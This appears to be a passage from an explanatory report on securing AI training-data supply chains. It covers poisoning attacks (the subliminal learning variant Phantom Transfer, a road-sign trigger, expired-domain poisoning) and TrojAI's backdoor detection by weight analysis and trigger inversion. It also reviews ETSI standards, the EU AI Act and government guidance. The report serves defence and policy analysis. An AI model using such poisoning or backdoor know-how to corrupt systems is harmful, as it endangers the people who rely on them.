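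In its original form, the effect also fails when teacher and student are different models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that passes between different models and survived all 11 data-level defences tested. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so the threat is more like a dishonest supplier than a stranger who slips in a few documents.

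A defender can also ignore what the data looks like and trace which examples caused the behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three methods of doing this on number sequences. For one model's liking for dogs, the 30% of sequences that the best method ranked highest were enough to produce the full effect. The method worked much less well for the same model's liking for elephants, and on another model the rankings of whole sequences were almost useless. A rival method did better by finding individual numbers on which teachers with different preferences disagreed. These numbers made up about 10% of the data, so the poison leaves a statistical trace. But to find it, the defender needs comparison teachers with other preferences, and a carmaker that doesn't know what an attacker wants would struggle to build them.

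### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

A company that buys a trained model may have no access to the training data. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set up the TrojAI programme with such buyers in mind. TrojAI began work in 2020 and concentrated on finding backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

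Weight analysis searches the model's parameters for statistical patterns that distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. It is fast and doesn't require running the model, but it works best when the model is small and the analyst has comparable models for reference. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger from the model's behaviour. For the road-sign system, an analyst would search for a small change that turns many different signs into "speed limit 80", and might find something like the yellow square. This takes far more computing than weight analysis but was arguably more successful in the programme's tests, particularly as the models grew.

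A positive result doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. Clean models also learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" in much the same way as planted ones. Natural trojans caused many of the false alarms in the programme. A carmaker would want to fix either fault, so the distinction may not matter much to it, but it matters a great deal to a supplier accused of sabotage.

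Detectors that worked on images often needed substantial changes to work on language, and many were tuned too closely to the models in a particular round of tests. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. The programme didn't evaluate agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters, so its successes are little evidence of how well detectors would work on today's leading systems.

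A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues report that existing techniques can weaken a backdoor but can't guarantee its complete removal without damaging the model. ETSI suggests frequent retraining on new data to reduce the influence of any one poisoned dataset, but concedes that this gives attackers more opportunities. A cautious developer might prefer to discard the model and train another from scratch, but it would need to know which data to leave out.

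## The missing rules and what has been written since

Hash checks, repeated training runs and audits cost money, and a data supplier has little reason to offer them unless a law, a standard or a customer requires them. In 2021 ETSI looked for rules on the AI data supply chain and found none.

### What the 2021 review found

ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) briefly reviews data law in the EU, the United States, Britain, Russia, Japan, Australia and China. Most of these laws protect privacy, so they depend on what the data contains, not how someone later uses it. A photograph of a stop sign needs protection if it shows a passer-by's face, but a mislabelled photograph of an empty junction raises no privacy question, even though it could do more damage to a road-sign system.

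The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data secure but doesn't prescribe how, so the parties to a contract have to work out what they need to do and make sure that their own suppliers do the same. ETSI thought the GDPR might help indirectly if it led developers to build more transparent models, which are easier to inspect for signs of corruption. It also saw a possible danger in the right to erasure. If many people had their records deleted from a dataset, a model trained on it might no longer be valid. An attacker could try to cause this deliberately, though ETSI gave no example of anyone doing so.

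Standards bodies had started work on AI but had not yet covered the security of its data supply chains. The joint committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC, for instance, had published a report on trustworthy AI in mid-2020 but nothing on this. Some British industries had their own standards for handling data, which ETSI considered useful for AI even though they were written for other purposes.

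The finding is a little less firm than it looks in the report's introduction. In the legal review, ETSI wrote that there were "few, if any" relevant legal instruments, but in the closing analysis it wrote that there were none. The review doesn't explain how the group searched. ETSI also noted that some of China's information security laws are so broad that they could apply to training data without mentioning it, and that readers would probably need expert help to tell whether they do. The safest reading is that ETSI found no rules written specifically to secure the data supply chain of AI, though more general rules may have applied.

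### Five principles in place of named technologies

ETSI could have recommended particular defences for a future standard. It decided against this because the techniques were changing quickly and often required a good understanding of practical AI. A standard takes years to write and revise, so a named defence might be obsolete before anyone had to use it. ETSI suggested five principles instead:

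- Use hash checks to protect data, and balance efficiency against security according to the risk.
- Where possible, fine-tune or regularly retrain models on data that the organisation has verified itself or has other reasons to trust.
- Follow standard cybersecurity practice, including least privilege, which means giving people only the access their work requires.
- Keep logs at all stages of processing and deployment, including measurements of how the model behaves.
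- Follow standard supply chain guidance, and assess data and models in the same way as any other component.

The first principle names a technique but not a particular algorithm, so it would still apply if SHA-256 were replaced. The second is harder to follow than it sounds, because a carmaker that needs to buy photographs probably doesn't have enough trustworthy ones already.

For the fifth principle, ETSI pointed to existing guidance from the British NCSC and from NIST. Under that guidance, a buyer should look into its suppliers' own security, set minimum standards for them, write these into contracts and keep checking. The carmaker would learn a good deal about the labelling firm this way, but not where each photograph came from. None of the five principles fills that gap, because the carmaker's own logs begin only when the data arrives.

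### A new number for the same report

TC SAI, the technical committee that succeeded ETSI's industry group, reissued the data supply chain report as TR 104 048 in January 2025. By May 2025, according to Cadzow, the committee had published 16 documents in 18 months.

When ETSI reissued the report as TR 104 048, it turned none of the advice into requirements and added little to the scope beyond an opening sentence about "the security problems arising from data supply chains". ETSI (2025) still described TR 104 048 in a catalogue of the committee's work with the wording of the 2020 plan, including the promise to scope requirements for traceability.

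### From advice to requirements

The requirements came in a separate document, which began as the British government's voluntary code of practice for AI security. ETSI developed the code into a Technical Specification in April 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. According to *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*, it contains 13 principles and 72 items that a company can track.

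In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company can still ignore the whole standard unless a law or a contract obliges it to comply, but a company that claims to comply has to meet every "shall" that applies to it. Four of the five principles from 2021 have a counterpart with that verb:

| Principle from 2021 | Closest provisions in EN 304 223 | Verb |
|---|---|---|
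| Hash checks | Developers release hashes for model components that they make available to others | shall |
| Retraining on trusted data | No equivalent. Developers, operators and those in charge of data check and clean data, and repeat this when they revise a model after feedback or continuous learning | shall |
| Standard security and least privilege | Developers keep development and tuning in separate environments, with technical controls that enforce least privilege | shall |
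| Logging | Developers keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts; operators log system and user actions | shall |
| | Operators analyse the logs for anomalies, including signs of data poisoning | should |
| Supply chain guidance | Developers and operators follow secure software supply chain processes, and assess the AI-specific risks of any external component | shall |

The hashing advice changed most. ETSI's 2021 advice was about data, whereas the 2025 requirement covers "model components". A supplier of road-sign photographs could therefore meet that requirement without hashing any of them. Another provision requires companies to have ways to "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure their assets", which include training data. Hashing would be an obvious way to do this, but ETSI leaves the method open.

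Operators have to collect logs, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse them. Even if they did, a backdoor that nobody has triggered would leave nothing unusual in the logs.

### Records of where data came from

EN 304 223 goes further than the 2021 principles on provenance, at least for public data. ETSI reasons that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so it says they "shall" document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. The record "should" include at least the source, such as a URL, and the date and time of collection.

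These details would help with the expired web domains described earlier. Suppose investigators find that an attacker bought a domain in March and replaced its pictures. A developer that had recorded addresses and download dates, rather than only the dataset's name, could check whether it had downloaded any pictures from that domain after the purchase.

The rule is weaker for data that a company buys, because ETSI says only that developers "should" document the sources of training data in general. A carmaker would have to record where it downloaded a public dataset, but could leave out which agency sold it other data and still comply with this part of the standard. The difference is hard to justify on security grounds, since ETSI had warned about outsourced processing in 2021.

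ETSI's *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (TS 104 224, 2025), a less prominent document, closes much of this gap. It is a Technical Specification on how to document an AI system so that a layperson can understand it. Four of the five items it lists for that documentation are mandatory: the purpose of the system, the sources of its data, the purpose of each source, and who is liable for each element. The entry on sources must cover where the data comes from and how the developer verifies that the source is authentic. This requirement applies to both purchased and public data.

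The fifth item, the methods for judging data quality, is only "strongly recommended". ETSI is also inconsistent about the mandatory items. The documentation "shall" identify them, but a later clause uses "should" for the questions the liable party has to answer about its data.

TS 104 224 also refers to TR 104 048 and sets requirements on the old report's subject. Data integrity "shall be assured" while data is sent or stored. For processing, the wording weakens to "should", because processing is meant to change the data, so a simple comparison of hash values no longer works. That is understandable, but processing includes labelling and cleaning, where ETSI saw the greatest opportunity for harmful changes.

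### The EU AI Act

The EU wrote some of this into law in 2024 when it adopted the AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Two of the Act's articles matter most for training data.

Article 10 deals with data governance. Providers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and testing data that meets certain quality criteria, and their practices must cover the origin of the data and steps such as labelling and cleaning. Much of the article is about fairness and suitability. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* quotes passages on the assumptions behind the data, whether there is enough of it, possible biases, and gaps that would prevent compliance.

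Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, explicitly covers data poisoning. It requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoning and against tampering with pre-trained components. A recruitment company that balanced its data between men and women could satisfy much of Article 10 and still have to show under Article 15 how it guards against someone corrupting that data.

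When ETSI compared its publications with the Act in May 2025, it matched TR 104 048 to Article 10 and saw some relevance to Article 25, on responsibilities along the value chain. In its entry for Article 15, ETSI mentions measures of accuracy and security but not poisoning, even though poisoning is the main subject of TR 104 048. ETSI did link the supply chain principle of its new security standard to both Articles 10 and 15. It described the mapping as indicative and warned that following one of its documents does not guarantee compliance with the matching article.

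Only harmonised standards give a company that guarantee, or something close to it. If a company follows one, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards for the AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them. The ones on data governance and cybersecurity are still pending. ETSI's experts can attend JTC 21 meetings, and JTC 21 can cite ETSI's documents, but following EN 304 223 does not give a company that presumption.

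JTC 21 has already published some related material. CEN-CENELEC's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025) is the first part of an international series that Europe has adopted. It gives concepts, terminology and examples, which help companies describe data quality more than prove that they have met Article 10.

The duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. However, the Act leaves cars to separate vehicle safety legislation, in which the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account, so Articles 10 and 15 would not bind the carmaker directly.

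### Guidance from governments

Governments were quicker to publish advice. In May 2025 the NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, published guidance on AI data security with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the Australian Signals Directorate and other partners. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a gradual change in the data a system encounters. Of everything published since 2021, this guidance comes closest to the tailored guidance ETSI called for.

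The NSA and its partners also included what ETSI's five principles had left out. They recommend tracking the provenance of data and using digital signatures, encryption, secure storage and trusted infrastructure. Their guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, particularly with sensitive or mission-critical data. An organisation that bought its model from someone else can protect the data it adds, but has to ask the developer about the rest.

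The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) followed in October with guidance on the wider AI supply chain, which it updated in March 2026. The guidance treats third-party datasets and pre-trained models together and warns that both can bring an existing compromise into an organisation. This joint treatment is useful to a company that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it on its own records, since checking only the records would miss a backdoor in the model. Neither document is binding, so a supplier that refuses to provide provenance records breaks no rule.

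### Measuring the quality of data

A buyer that wants to set minimum standards for a supplier also needs something to measure. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from a separate committee on data, defines 18 measures with formulas. One is completeness, the share of required values that are present. In ETSI's example, five records from an industrial pump should contain 25 values but three are missing, so completeness is 22/25, or 88%.

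Other measures, including integrity, label quality, traceability and lineage, are closer to the concerns of the 2021 report. The researchers tried the set on two public datasets, one of sensor readings from aircraft engines and one from a US census. According to Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, the engine data did well, while the census data contained unprotected personal information and a possible gender bias. About 31% of the men were high earners, compared with about 11% of the women. The researchers also released a free tool that scores a dataset on all 18 measures.

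These scores would help a carmaker reject careless work, but they are a poor defence against a targeted attack. Suppose 50 photographs in a set of a million show a stop sign with a yellow square and carry the label "speed limit 80". No value is missing, so completeness is 100%. If every other label is right, the accuracy of the labels is 99.995%, which most buyers would consider excellent. To measure that accuracy exactly, the carmaker would have to check all million labels. If it checked 1,000 at random, it would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the 50.

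ETSI published the metrics in a Technical Report, so they are not requirements either. It recommended turning the definitions into a specification later, with standard test methods.

### Is data like any other component?

The newer documents raise doubt about the fifth principle of 2021, that companies can assess data like any other part of a system. ETSI itself seemed less than certain of this, writing elsewhere in the 2021 report that manipulated data is a greater security risk to a machine-learning system than to a traditional one. It also cited Microsoft's advice that companies assume their data and data providers are compromised.

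ETSI's emphasis had shifted by the time of EN 304 223. ETSI justified a separate standard for AI by citing its "distinct differences compared to traditional software" and put data poisoning first among the new risks. ETSI (2026) repeated the point when it announced the standard that January. The standard still requires developers to follow secure *software* supply chain processes, so in practice ETSI keeps the conventional methods and adds to them.

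There are good reasons to keep them. A dishonest employee at a labelling firm is a familiar insider threat, and restricting access limits the damage whether the files contain photographs or invoices. The 2022 attack on PyTorch came through an ordinary software component. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also focused on suppliers in 2025 with an approach it called "Know Your Supplier". That approach makes sense for a carmaker with three photo agencies and one labelling firm, because it can question, inspect and sue all of them.

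It makes much less sense for a vast collection of pictures from the open web. The developer can't vet the owner of every website, and a site may change hands after the developer has checked it. Inspection is also less reliable for data than for software, because a programmer can often work out what suspicious code does by reading it, while poisoned examples can look entirely ordinary.

Repairing a trained model also differs from repairing software. A software supplier that finds a fault can usually correct the faulty lines and release a new version. A developer that finds poisoned photographs can delete them from the dataset, but the trained model keeps what it learned from them. ETSI allows for this by requiring security updates only "where possible" and requiring contingency plans for cases where no update is available. If the plan is to train a new model from scratch, provenance records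 would show which other photographs came from the same source as the poisoned ones.
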